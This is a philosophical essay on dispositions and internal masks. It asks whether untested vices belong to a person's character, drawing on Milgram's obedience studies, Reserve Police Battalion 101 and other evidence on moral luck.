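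A regime has taken a decent man's child hostage. If an officer ordered him to beat a prisoner, he would do it, because the regime would kill the child if he refused. The threat is a mimic, since it would make him act as a cruel man acts without making him cruel. Lewis's repair does not obviously help, because the man's love for his child, together with the order, would cause the beating. We have to describe the response that is characteristic of cruelty more carefully, as hurting others out of malice or indifference.

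Lewis similarly suggested that fragile things break through a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't involve a Hater of Styrofoam. But he noted that not every word for a disposition requires such a process. HIV counts as a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defenses against other infections. "Cruel" seems to work like "fragile", while "dangerous" works more like "lethal", since the prisoner has good reason to fear the hostage's father whatever the father's motives.

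Finally, a woman often feels an urge to humiliate people who annoy her, and always restrains it.

| Person | Simple counterfactual | Is it true? | Is the disposition present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised guard | If a prisoner defied him, he would beat the prisoner | No | Yes |
| Coward whom danger would change | If he were in serious danger, he would run | No | Yes, until the danger changes him |
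| Father of the hostage | If an officer ordered him to beat a prisoner, he would | Yes | No, he is not cruel |
| Woman who restrains herself | If someone annoyed her, she would humiliate them | No | Disputed |

Anyone who judged these people only by the counterfactuals would think better of the guard than of the father, and sometimes that is the right way to judge. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, adapts an example in which a factory worker packs fragile objects in foam and a vandal in a hurry tries to smash them through the packaging. The worker thinks all the objects are disposed to break when struck, and the vandal thinks the well-packed ones are not. Both are right, because they have different circumstances in mind. A prisoner who wants to know whether he is safe this afternoon can judge the guard as the vandal judges the objects, but a warden deciding whether to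 leave the guard alone on the night shift needs to judge him as the worker does.

### Whether self-control hides a vice or removes it

The woman who restrains herself regularly feels cruel urges, so her disposition to *feel* them isn't hidden. The dispute is about whether she is also disposed to *act* cruelly. If a mask can be internal to the agent, she may have this disposition and keep it in check. If it can't, her self-control means she lacks the disposition.

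Randolph Clarke thinks that finks and masks can be internal. He imagines a strong man whose own body would sap his strength whenever he touched a heavy object. Clarke considers him strong until he touches one, because he has a strong person's muscles. Clarke also recalls a childhood football game in which he broke free of the defenders and then dropped the ball short of the goal line. He thinks he had the power to take the ball all the way, but his own tendency to drop it interfered. External finks and masks interfere with dispositions in the same way, so it may seem arbitrary to accept those and reject internal ones.

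Choi objects that Clarke's reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminum has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but it quickly forms a protective layer of oxide. Clarke's reasoning implies that aluminum is disposed to rust and that its own chemistry masks this disposition. It also implies that a healthy bird in flight is disposed to fall because of its weight. Choi thinks that aluminum isn't disposed to rust and the bird isn't disposed to fall.

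Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, side with Choi in a debate about what it means to follow a rule. They argue that an agent does not really have a disposition that conflicts with the agent's other, fairly permanent dispositions. They also think it would be absurd to say that most people are disposed to be poisoned by milk and that lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, masks this disposition. On their view, it should matter whether the woman's restraint is a lasting part of her or an effort she is making this week.

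Lauren Ashwell has raised a simple difficulty for this side: if the disposition isn't there, it is unclear what the restraint is for. One can reply that without the restraint, the thing would *acquire* the disposition. Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, tries to block this reply with a robot called Batfink, which carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it. A built-in modulator disconnects the battery on contact. His argument goes roughly like this:

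1. Suppose that Batfink is not disposed to electrocute people while it has the modulator, but would be if someone took it out.
2. Taking it out adds no part or positive feature to Batfink. The only difference is that Batfink now lacks a modulator.
3. A mere absence cannot give a thing a new disposition.
4. So Batfink had the disposition all along.

The claim about absences is the most doubtful step. Lewis refused to restrict causal bases to positive properties because he thought that absences make a causal difference, whatever we call it. A defender of Choi could likewise argue that the lack of a modulator is part of what makes a robot deadly.

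Still, Tugby's argument leads to a useful test. He holds that a thing has an internal fink if it has a part that we would ordinarily expect to give it the disposition, and if someone could remove the supposed fink without making any other positive change. Aluminum fails the test because nobody can stop it from forming the oxide layer without turning it into something else, such as an alloy. The bird passes, and Tugby accepts this result because a bird has to work constantly to stay in the air.

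If the woman's restraint is like the modulator, a separate capacity that exhaustion could switch off without changing the rest of her mind, then she passes the test and her cruelty is there all along. But she may restrain herself by thinking of how humiliation feels to the other person and caring about it. Removing that restraint would change what she cares about, so the test would give no reason to think she has a hidden disposition to act cruelly.

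Haug (2021) cites recent evidence that highly self-controlled people have relatively few desires that conflict with their judgment and are not especially good at suppressing such desires. This suggests that the woman, who has such urges by stipulation, is not typical, but it doesn't settle what to say about her.

Kittle offers a different way to separate Clarke's cases from Choi's. He thinks that "disposed to break when dropped" does not pick out a single disposition until we specify the circumstances. In his example, a metallurgist tests metal rods at 10 to 20 kelvin, where some of them break. At home, the metallurgist would say that the same rods are not disposed to break, but even there they have the disposition to break *at extremely low temperatures*. Likewise, even on mornings when she is well rested, the woman may have the disposition to humiliate people when she is exhausted.

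Kittle adds that dispositions differ in how often something must act on them to count as having them. A man can be irascible even if he loses his temper only half the time, and a football player who scores on 30 percent of his runs and drops the ball on 20 percent can be disposed to do both. Two opposite dispositions conflict only if both require a high rate in the same circumstances. If a bird has to fly in 90 percent of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall only if falling in 10 percent of cases or fewer is enough.

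This seems the most helpful answer for self-control. A woman who lashes out one time in twenty may have both a disposition to restrain herself and a weaker disposition to be cruel. But if another woman would restrain herself in every circumstance she could be in, drunk or sober, watched or alone, it is hard to see what it would mean to say she has a hidden disposition to act cruelly.

### Counting situations

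Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, analyse dispositions partly by how often an object would respond in the relevant way. They reject both the simple conditional and attempts to make it more specific. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, describes their main example, a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block withstands great force, but if it lands on one corner at just the right angle with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. Breaking in that one ordinary kind of fall doesn't make the block fragile. A fragile crystal glass might likewise survive one particular kind of fall.

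On their proposal, a thing is disposed to give a response under some condition if and only if it would give that response in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which the condition holds. The suitable proportion depends partly on context. The proposal also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, which is puzzling if fragility depends on a single conditional that is either true or false.

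To apply this to people, suppose there are 100 kinds of temptation to steal (the numbers are invented) and two accountants, Ruth and Paul. Ruth would give in to 3 of them, all involving a relative who urgently needs money. This is her Achilles' heel. Paul would give in to 60, but to none of Ruth's three. Suppose also that each faces only one temptation in their whole career, a relative's medical bill. Ruth steals, and Paul doesn't, because he was lucky in the temptation he got. The statement "if faced with this temptation, this person would steal" is therefore true of Ruth and false of Paul, even though Paul is much more disposed to steal, since he would give in to 60 percent of the temptations and she would give in to 3 percent.

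The result depends on giving each kind of temptation the same weight. If Ruth's three kinds instead made up 45 percent of the temptations that accountants actually meet, and the other 97 shared the remaining 55 percent equally, Ruth would steal in 45 percent of cases and Paul in about 34 percent. An employer might well prefer these figures, but they depend as much on the profession as on the two accountants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such weights as a serious difficulty for the proposal. It adds that there are infinitely many fully specific situations, so it isn't clear what a proportion of them would be. The list of 100 kinds avoids this problem only because someone has already decided what counts as one kind.

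The threshold also varies by trait. Someone who would kill in 3 arguments out of 100 is surely murderous, though someone who would lose his temper that often is not irascible.

Vetter raises a further problem about chance. Suppose a third accountant, Carl, has a 99 percent chance of giving in to each of the 100 temptations. On Hájek's view, a 1 percent chance of resisting is enough to make "he would steal" false, so it is false for all 100 temptations. Carl then scores 0 out of 100 and counts as more honest than Ruth. Vetter proposes counting complete possible situations, including how each one turns out, so that Carl steals in about 99 percent of them. She argues that a plate is fragile because it breaks in nearly all the relevant cases, even if quantum mechanics makes "it would break" false.

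If Vetter is right, doubts about whether the emigrant would have served don't automatically extend to his dispositions. He might have been strongly disposed in 1930 to take part in persecution even though there is no fact about which history would have happened had he stayed.

Counting situations also gives plausible results for the guard, who would beat defiant prisoners in the many situations where nobody is watching, and for the father, who would obey such orders only in the few where someone threatens his child. It gives less support to the idea that something internal can mask a disposition. The woman has her self-control in every situation, so if it never fails, she acts cruelly in none of them. On this point Manley and Wasserman's proposal supports Choi's verdict, although Choi defends the simple analysis that they reject.

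### Masked abilities

Michael Fara extends the idea of masking from dispositions to abilities. On his view, a person is able to do something in certain circumstances if and only if they have a disposition to do it when they try to do it in those circumstances (as stated in Pruss 2013, *The dispositional account of ability, the Principle of Alternate Possibility and compatibilism*). A mask can then make an attempt fail without taking the ability away. For example, a gymnast on a rocking boat may fall every time she tries a handstand and still have the ability to do one.

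Fara uses this view to defend the principle that someone who acts freely must have been able to do otherwise. The best-known counterexamples come from Harry Frankfurt. In a typical one, a man decides on his own to commit a crime, while a neuroscientist stands ready to take over his brain if he shows any sign of backing out. The neuroscientist never has to intervene. The man seems fully responsible, although he would not have succeeded in backing out if he had tried. On Fara's view, the neuroscientist only masks the man's ability to back out, as packing masks the fragility of a glass, and the man still has a disposition to refrain when he tries to.

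The example is easier for Fara because the obstacle is outside the man. If an addict's own craving would defeat any attempt to abstain, Fara can say that the addict is able to abstain only if the craving is an internal mask, and Choi would deny that it is.

*Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle, 2010) objects that accounts like Fara's fail to distinguish global abilities, which a person has across a wide range of circumstances, from local ones, which depend on their situation. The gymnast on the boat has the global ability to do a handstand but not the local one. Likewise, the man in Frankfurt's example has the global ability to back out of a crime, but he could not have backed out of this one with the neuroscientist standing by.

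## Evidence on how people act when their circumstances change

Nobody can observe what the emigrant would have done if he had stayed in Germany in the 1930s. The only evidence is what he says he would have done, how he behaved in the situations he did face, and how other people behaved in situations like the one he missed.

### Asking him

People often overestimate how well they will behave. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), surveyed Cornell students a few weeks before a charity sold daffodils on campus. 83 percent said they would buy at least one flower, and on average they guessed that 56 percent of their fellow students would, but only 43 percent of those surveyed did. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give away $2.44 of a $5 fee and that others would give $1.83, but students who actually had the money gave $1.53. In both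 experiments, students predicted other people's behavior more accurately than their own.

Kerry Kawakami and colleagues found a larger error in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (2009). A participant waited in a room with two actors, a black man and a white man. The black man lightly bumped the white man's knee on his way out, and in the harshest version the white man then used a racial slur. When the black man came back, the experimenter asked the participant to pick one of the two as a partner for a task. Other people, who only read about the scene or watched it on video, expected to be upset, and only about a fifth of them said they would pick the white man. The participants who were in the room reported little distress, and more than 60 percent of them picked him.

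So if the emigrant swore in 1946 that he would never have worked in a camp, this would be weak evidence, because a man who would have worked in one would very probably have sworn the same thing.

### Looking at his record

His past conduct seems a better guide. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, for example by changing their answers while grading their own tests or by keeping coins from a puzzle. They reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that a child who was honest in one kind of test was only slightly more likely than other children to be honest in another. The average correlation was about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that a child who cheated on the first had about a 62 percent chance of cheating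 on the second, compared with 38 percent for a child who didn't.

The philosopher John Doris used findings like these in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue against the ordinary idea of character. If people had robust traits such as honesty and compassion, he reasoned, those traits would show up reliably across very different situations, and trivial changes wouldn't make much difference. He cites a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. On the way to give a short talk, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who believed they were late. Doris concluded that most people have only local traits, such as honesty when grading one's own test. If he is right, the emigrant may have had many narrow dispositions, and his life in Buenos Aires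 may never have given him a reason to show the relevant ones.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein had already replied to this kind of skepticism in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979). He argued that a single occasion is a poor measure of a person, as a single exam question is of a student, and that conduct averaged over many occasions is far more predictable. For example, if single tests correlate at 0.23, a child's average over ten tests should correlate at about 0.75 with the same child's average over ten others. Low consistency from one situation to the next is therefore compatible with large and stable differences between people.

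But averaging helps much less with predicting one particular act. On the same assumptions, the ten-test average correlates at only about 0.42 with a single further test, and no record, however long, can raise that correlation above 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Thirty years of honest invoices are good evidence that the emigrant would keep sending honest invoices, but predicting how he would have acted in a camp is harder still, because a camp is so unlike the situations in his record.

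### Milgram's experiments

The remaining method is to watch other people. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and laborers, for what he called a study of memory and learning. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer. The teacher had 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts, and was told to move up one with each shock. The shocks were fake, but each teacher had first been given a real one of 45 volts.

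At 300 volts, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four prods to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." He ended the session only if the fourth failed.

Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, five men refused to go past that level, and the other nine stopped between 315 and 375. Many of the men sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their skin.

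People whom Milgram asked to predict the results of his obedience experiment greatly underestimated how many participants would obey. Fourteen Yale seniors majoring in psychology predicted on average that 1.2 percent would continue to the highest shock. Milgram also asked psychiatrists about a version in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts. He recalled in *The Perils of Obedience* that they expected most people to stop there and only 4 percent to reach 300 volts. In that version, 25 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) put this at about 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate for that outcome.

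The figure of 65 percent, which comes from the first version, is the famous one, but Milgram ran 23 versions. Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6 percent, did so. The rate depended heavily on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads out the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
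| Learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter is called away and leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Of the men who read out the words, 92.5 percent went along, compared with 10 percent of those who saw two fellow teachers refuse. If the two groups were alike at the start, and if there are facts about what each man would have done in the other arrangement, then at least 82.5 percent of such men would have gone along in the first arrangement but not in the second. This is strong evidence that circumstances decide how most people act in a situation like this, though it doesn't identify those people.

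When the men chose the shock level themselves (last row of the table), almost none gave the strongest shock. The orders therefore gave them a reason or a pressure they otherwise lacked, rather than simply releasing a wish to hurt people, as Glaucon thought the ring of Gyges would.

Groups of 40 are small, though, so if 26 of 40 people obey, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 78 percent. Milgram also ran one version twice with different actors. The first time, 26 participants went to the end, and the second time, 20 did. The change of actors may have mattered, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

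### Did the participants believe it?

A participant who thought the shocks were fake provides little evidence about what he would do with real ones. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) revisited an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed that they were hurting the learner gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. The data came from 656 questionnaires. Perry told Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

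Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, reply that disbelief in the shocks cannot easily explain how participants behaved in Milgram's laboratory or in the many replications. They also summarized their argument in Scientific American, in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They found that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief, and asked why people would get so upset over shocks they knew to be fake. Doris has a stake in this, since his case against robust character relies partly on such experiments.

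The two teams read the same archive differently, and the questionnaires probably can't show which reading is right. Milgram told participants that the learner was unharmed before asking what they had believed, so a man who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to remember having doubts. Some of the doubts were presumably real, and if so, the 65 percent figure overstates how many of these men would knowingly have tortured a stranger.

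It is also unclear whether "obedience" describes what the participants did. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy recoded 136 audio recordings from four versions close to the baseline. According to Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, they found that participants who kept giving shocks broke the rules of the supposed memory study most of the time. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter also strayed from the procedure, often going beyond the four standard prods.

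### Replications

Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment under modern ethical rules and reported the results in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). In Milgram's data, 79 percent of the people who continued after the learner's first demand for release, at 150 volts, went on to the end. Burger therefore stopped each session once it was clear whether the participant would go past that point. He also screened out volunteers whom the experience might harm. Of 40 participants, 28 (70 percent) were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in the matching version of Milgram's study. Nobody tested how many of those 28 would have gone on to the end, but if 79 percent had, the rate for all participants would have been about 55 percent.

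Burger ran a second version in which another supposed participant refused to go on, and 19 of 30 people (63 percent) continued anyway. In Milgram's version with two defiant teachers, 10 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Perhaps one rebel is much less persuasive than two. Burger also counted everyone who was ready to go past 150 volts, not just those who would have reached 450, so some of his 19 might have stopped later.

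In a Polish experiment that also stopped at 150 volts, 90 percent went to the top level, according to Pacific Standard's *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders*. More recently, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, recruited people online and used a smaller, computer-connected device. They again found obedience close to Milgram's levels. Holding the sessions at a university did not significantly affect obedience, nor did presenting them as science rather than marketing. The basic result has held up fairly well across decades and countries. It doesn't establish how closely a laboratory resembles a concentration camp, since Milgram's participants gave up an hour of their evening and expected the learner to go home afterward.

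### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Historians can study people who really did kill. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men from Hamburg. Most were middle-aged, many were working-class, and they had grown up before the Nazis came to power. On July 13, 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. Unusually, he then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

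About a dozen did, roughly 2 or 3 percent of the battalion. Others asked to be excused once the shooting began, or hid, or slipped away. By evening the battalion had murdered around 1,500 people. Browning estimated that between 10 and 20 percent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it, and that at least 80 percent carried on until the end. Those who refused faced mockery and unpleasant duties but no serious punishment, so fear for their lives doesn't explain what the others did. Drawing on Milgram, Browning put more weight on conformity, deference to authority and the men's reluctance to leave the killing to their comrades.

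Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but argued that the men killed because they thought it right to kill Jews, and that this "eliminationist" antisemitism had been widespread in Germany long before 1933. He pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered and to photographs in which the killers looked proud. Both historians relied largely on interrogations from the 1960s, when the men had good reason to lie. Goldhagen therefore discounted self-serving testimony unless other evidence supported it. Browning objected that this rule excludes most of the evidence that could count against Goldhagen's thesis. He also pointed to a small group of Luxembourgers in the battalion, who had not grown up in German political culture but seem to have acted much like the rest, though there is little evidence about them.

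If Goldhagen is right, a typical German businessman who emigrated to Argentina in 1930 may already have felt the relevant hatred and merely had no occasion to act on it there. On Browning's account, he may have had nothing worse than a normal wish to fit in. Browning seems to explain better why so many men went along, but Goldhagen's evidence of cruelty that no one had ordered shows that some of them did more than that.

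Neither reading can show what difference the circumstances made. These men lived unremarkable lives in Hamburg and then became killers in Poland, but we have no otherwise identical battalion to compare them with, whose commander made a different speech or whose members had spent the 1930s abroad.

### Regiments at Verdun

Julia Cagé, Anna Dagorret, Pauline Grosjean and Saumitra Jha found something closer to such a comparison in France. Their *Heroes and Villains* (2023) begins with the battle of Verdun in 1916, where Philippe Pétain commanded the defense for the first months and became a national hero. From 1940, he headed the Vichy regime, which collaborated with Nazi Germany.

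The French army rotated its regiments through Verdun, so a regiment's dates there had little to do with the politics of its men. Fifty-three percent of the line regiments served there under Pétain, the hero of Verdun. Regiments recruited locally, so some towns had many men who had served under him there, while otherwise similar towns did not. Cagé and colleagues counted the collaborators from each town using a declassified French intelligence list of 95,314 people. The list included members of fascist parties, volunteers for German forces and members of the paramilitary groups that hunted Jews and the Resistance.

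Towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun produced about 7 percent more collaborators. The army's rotation of regiments through Verdun was close to arbitrary, so it is hard to attribute the difference to those towns already being more authoritarian. A villager had as little control over the army's schedule in 1916 as Expatriate had over her firm's decision to transfer her. The study comes closer to isolating luck than a case history can, because it compares people who differed, as far as anyone can tell, only in something that none of them chose.

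The effect is modest. Suppose one group of towns produced 1,000 collaborators and a matching group with the link to Pétain produced 1,070. Then at least 70 people in the second group collaborated who would not have done so if their regiments had arrived at Verdun at another time, though nobody can identify which people they were. If the link never turned anyone away from collaboration, the other 1,000 would have collaborated anyway, so the chance that the rotation made the difference for a given collaborator in the second group is about 6.5 percent.

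The study also concerns only one of the two kinds of case that circumstantial moral luck covers. Residents of all these towns lived through the same defeat and regime, so they had broadly similar opportunities to collaborate, but they had come to admire different things over the previous 24 years. The extra collaborators therefore resemble the businessman whom propaganda would have changed, or the twins raised in different countries, more than the corruptible judge whom nobody tried to bribe.

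### What "65 percent obeyed" says about one man

Suppose the emigrant had been exactly the sort of person Milgram recruited, and that service in a camp were exactly like the experiment. Even then, the experiment would not show what he would have done, because the same result could come from two very different populations. In the first, 65 of every 100 men are certain to obey and 35 are certain to refuse. In the second, all 100 are alike, and each has a 65 percent chance of obeying on any occasion. If Milgram could have put the same 100 men through the experiment twice, with no memory of the first session, the difference would have shown:

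| Outcome for 100 men | 65 certain to obey, 35 certain to refuse | Each has a 65 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Obey in the first session | 65 | 65 |
| Obey in both | 65 | about 42 |
| Obey in one and refuse in the other | 0 | about 46 |
| Refuse in both | 35 | about 12 |

Milgram observed only the first row. He could not run the second session because each man knew by then that the shocks were fake. The real population presumably includes some men nearly certain to obey, some nearly certain to refuse and many in between.

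The right odds for a bet on a stranger are 65 to 35 whichever population he comes from. Courts that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend rely on group figures in a similar way. But in the first population, there is a fact about what each man would have done, and the 65 percent reflects our ignorance of it. In the second, the percentage describes the man himself, and if Hájek is right about untossed coins, there may be no further fact about what he would have done.

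More information about the man would change the odds but not remove this problem. In Milgram's experiments, 10 percent of participants obeyed to the end when two colleagues defied the experimenter, and 92.5 percent did when they only had to read out the words. A historian who knew which post the emigrant would have had, and who would have worked beside him, could predict his conduct with much better than 65 percent accuracy. But if a hundred men from the first population had sailed to Argentina, neighbors who treated them all as would-be wrongdoers would have been wrong about 35 of them, with no way of telling which.

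## Whether an untested vice is part of a person's character

Suppose we learned which of the hundred emigrants would have obeyed, and the man in Buenos Aires was one of them. He still hasn't hurt anyone. Whether he already has a vice is a separate question from whether he is to blame for it, but one influential view answers both. It holds that people deserve praise and blame for their characters, and that his character is as bad as the officer's.

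### Conduct as evidence

Norvin Richards defended this view in *Luck and Desert* (1986), and Judith Jarvis Thomson in *Morality and Bad Luck* (1989). Both held that a person's actions matter chiefly because they show what the person is like. Hartman, in *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, groups them with Nicholas Rescher, who compared a would-be thief with a cousin who gets the chance to steal and takes it. Rescher thought that the cousins had different moral records but the same moral standing, and that the difference lay only in what other people could know.

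The view also explains why we treat an actual collaborator, who has shown us what he is like, more harshly than the emigrant, who has shown us very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richards thinks we do judge people for what they would have done, and that their actions are often our best evidence of it. So the emigrant may deserve the same treatment as the collaborator even though we aren't entitled to give it to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richards as saying that a culprit can be "lucky or unlucky in how clear his deserts are".

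This explanation fits some of our caution. Blaming every emigrant would wrong those who would have refused, a risk that doesn't arise with a man whose service record is in the archives. But the explanation has trouble with wrongs that almost everyone commits under pressure, because committing one reveals little about any one person. When Milgram's participants only had to read out the words, 92.5 percent obeyed. If 30 percent of the participants were unusually callous (an invented figure) and all of these obeyed, they would make up about 32 percent of those who obeyed, hardly more than their share of all participants.

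At Józefów, at least 80 percent of the men assigned to shoot kept shooting until the end. If they were typical of men in that position, learning that one of them shot all day should change our opinion of his character only a little, yet we blame him enormously. Richards could answer that the shooting reveals a vice most people share, but that would mean most people are about as bad as the men who shot. George Sher, whom Hartman cites, makes a more general objection that everyone would do any given terrible thing in *some* circumstances, so if blame attaches to traits people never act on, we are all as blameworthy as the people who actually do such things.

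### When nothing is left to find out

If we judged the two men differently only because our knowledge is limited, we should judge them alike once we knew everything. Thomson considers such a case with her two judges, Actual and Counterfactual. She grants that only Actual is guilty of taking a bribe, but she doesn't think he deserves more indignation than Counterfactual. She thinks it would be rank injustice for God, who would know how corrupt Counterfactual was, to throw Actual into a deeper circle of hell.

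Many people hesitate to blame would-be wrongdoers as much as actual wrongdoers, even when the case is fully described. Hanna reports that David Enoch and Andrei Marmor attribute this hesitation to the difficulty of knowing what someone would have done. They have a point, since readers may accept the stipulation that Expatriate would have acted just as badly and still picture a woman who might not have. But this reply could explain away any hesitation, so it helps to find cases where our verdict changes even though our knowledge of what the person would have done stays the same.

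The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two versions of the emigrant. If he would have been a guard who gleefully shot hundreds of people, we may be inclined to call him an undiscovered monster and judge him as harshly as a guard who really did this. If he would only have refused to shelter a Jewish family, we are much less sure, because we might have failed in the same way. We know as much about him in one version as in the other, so ignorance can't explain the difference. His character might explain it, since glee at killing suggests real cruelty, while many frightened people who aren't especially cruel would have refused to shelter the family. Richards and Thomson can accept this explanation, but they would then have to judge the people who really did turn families away just as leniently.

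The officer and the emigrant are also a worse example for the character view than the judges, who are alike until someone offers one of them a bribe. As Hartman points out, the officer's years in the camp and the emigrant's years in Argentina would have given them different characters. Richards and Thomson would then have no reason to judge them alike. On their view, the emigrant is equally to blame only if he was ready to serve before he sailed, and only for as long as he stayed ready.

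### Whether a vice must show itself

Alvarez (2017), in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?*, argues that a person who has never manifested a trait such as cruelty in any way doesn't have it, whereas a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A cruel man can still be cruel while he is asleep. But Alvarez says that someone who has never been in a position to act bravely is not brave, although it may be true that she *would have been* brave in the right circumstances. Likewise, the emigrant may not be cruel even if he would have been cruel in a camp.

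Alvarez concludes that a stereotype, even one based on an accurate statistic about a group, doesn't establish that a particular member has the trait, because he must have manifested it himself. If she is right, neighbors who inferred from "65 percent would have obeyed" that the emigrant was servile might be mistaken even if he would have obeyed, because he may never have shown servility.

Richards similarly holds that people deserve blame only for traits they have enacted, but he thinks every trait gets enacted sooner or later, so luck affects when a vice comes out and in what kind of act. A man in Buenos Aires who would have groveled before a camp commandant presumably grovels before his manager. Hartman replies that if people have narrow traits of the kind Doris describes, some of these may never come out. A man in the import business, for example, has little occasion to show that he would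 hurt prisoners on command.

Alvarez speaks of inner as well as outer manifestations of a vice. If feelings and thoughts count, Nagel's envious man manifests his vice by hating his rivals' success, even though he behaves perfectly, so he is not a counterexample to Alvarez. The same is true of the conceited man, who dwells with secret satisfaction on his own superiority, though Nagel says that conceit "need not be displayed". The emigrant may also have manifested a vice inwardly, for example if he was pleased to read in November 1938 that mobs had burned synagogues all over Germany, even if he said nothing to anyone.

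Counting feelings makes the requirement more plausible, but it leaves some odd cases. Hartman imagines that a neurosurgeon kidnaps Jim, a saint, and gives him all the moral vices while leaving his memories and skills intact. Afterward, Jim finds himself wanting to do nasty things to people. Alvarez's requirement seems to imply that Jim is not yet cruel while he lies unconscious after the operation, and that he becomes cruel just by waking up and having a cruel thought. It may be more natural to say that he is already cruel and that his first cruel thought will reveal it.

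Alvarez observes that evidence of courage in an untested person would have to come from displays of related qualities, such as fearlessness, and she takes this to support her view. But her observation is about how we find out what people are like, and someone who believes in hidden vices can agree with it.

### A cruel act and a cruel person

Thomas Hurka, in *Virtuous Act, Virtuous Dispositions* (2006), notes that we apply words like "brave" and "malicious" both to people and their lasting traits and to particular acts and momentary feelings. Philosophers who follow Aristotle start from the trait, so that an act is fully virtuous only if it comes from a stable disposition. Hurka starts from the act and its motive. He imagines a military committee deciding whether to give a soldier a medal for bravery. It would be absurd for a member to object that the soldier might lack a stable disposition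 to do such things, because the committee only needs to know what he did and why.

Ordinary praise seems to work the same way. We call an act generous while knowing nothing else about the person who did it, and we wouldn't conclude from that one act that she is generous in general. So our praise of the act can't rely on her having a lasting trait.

If vice is a lasting disposition, an emigrant who left Germany ready to persecute people had a vice all along. If vice lies in particular motives and acts, we have to judge him by the life he actually led, and what counts against him is any contempt or pleasure in cruelty he felt. Someone who agrees with Hurka can still call the disposition bad because of the acts and feelings it would tend to produce, even if it never produces them.

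Hurka's approach also makes the officer easier to judge. If few people have robust traits, as the experiments on character suggest, he may have had no lasting trait of cruelty when he arrived at the camp, but what he did there was still cruel.

### Blame for what one cannot help

Suppose the emigrant did have a vice. He presumably didn't choose it, so by the control principle he shouldn't be blamed for it. Adams (1985) argues in *Involuntary Sins* that people can sometimes be blamed for what they didn't choose. By his definition, a person has direct voluntary control over something when he would do it right away if and only if he fully tried or chose to do it. Getting angry, unlike sitting down, usually doesn't meet this condition. Yet if a man is furious with a friend for no good reason, his anger is still a fault, even though he deserves credit for keeping himself from hitting or insulting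 the friend.

Adams's best example is self-righteousness. Two friends are in conflict, and one behaves badly while the other behaves almost impeccably. But the second cares more about being in the right than about the friendship, and he would hate to lose his position of superiority. Adams argues that the second friend's fault is having this motive, not acting on it, because what he chose to do was his duty and nobody thinks he should have chosen otherwise. He probably couldn't get rid of the motive by deciding to, and if he pretends to be humble, he is insincere as well.

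Opponents can say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, that we confuse blaming someone for an attitude with blaming him for expressing it in his acts or for failing to do anything about it. That is a reasonable account of a racist who knows his prejudices and never tries to change them. It works less well for the self-righteous man, who may not know he has the motive.

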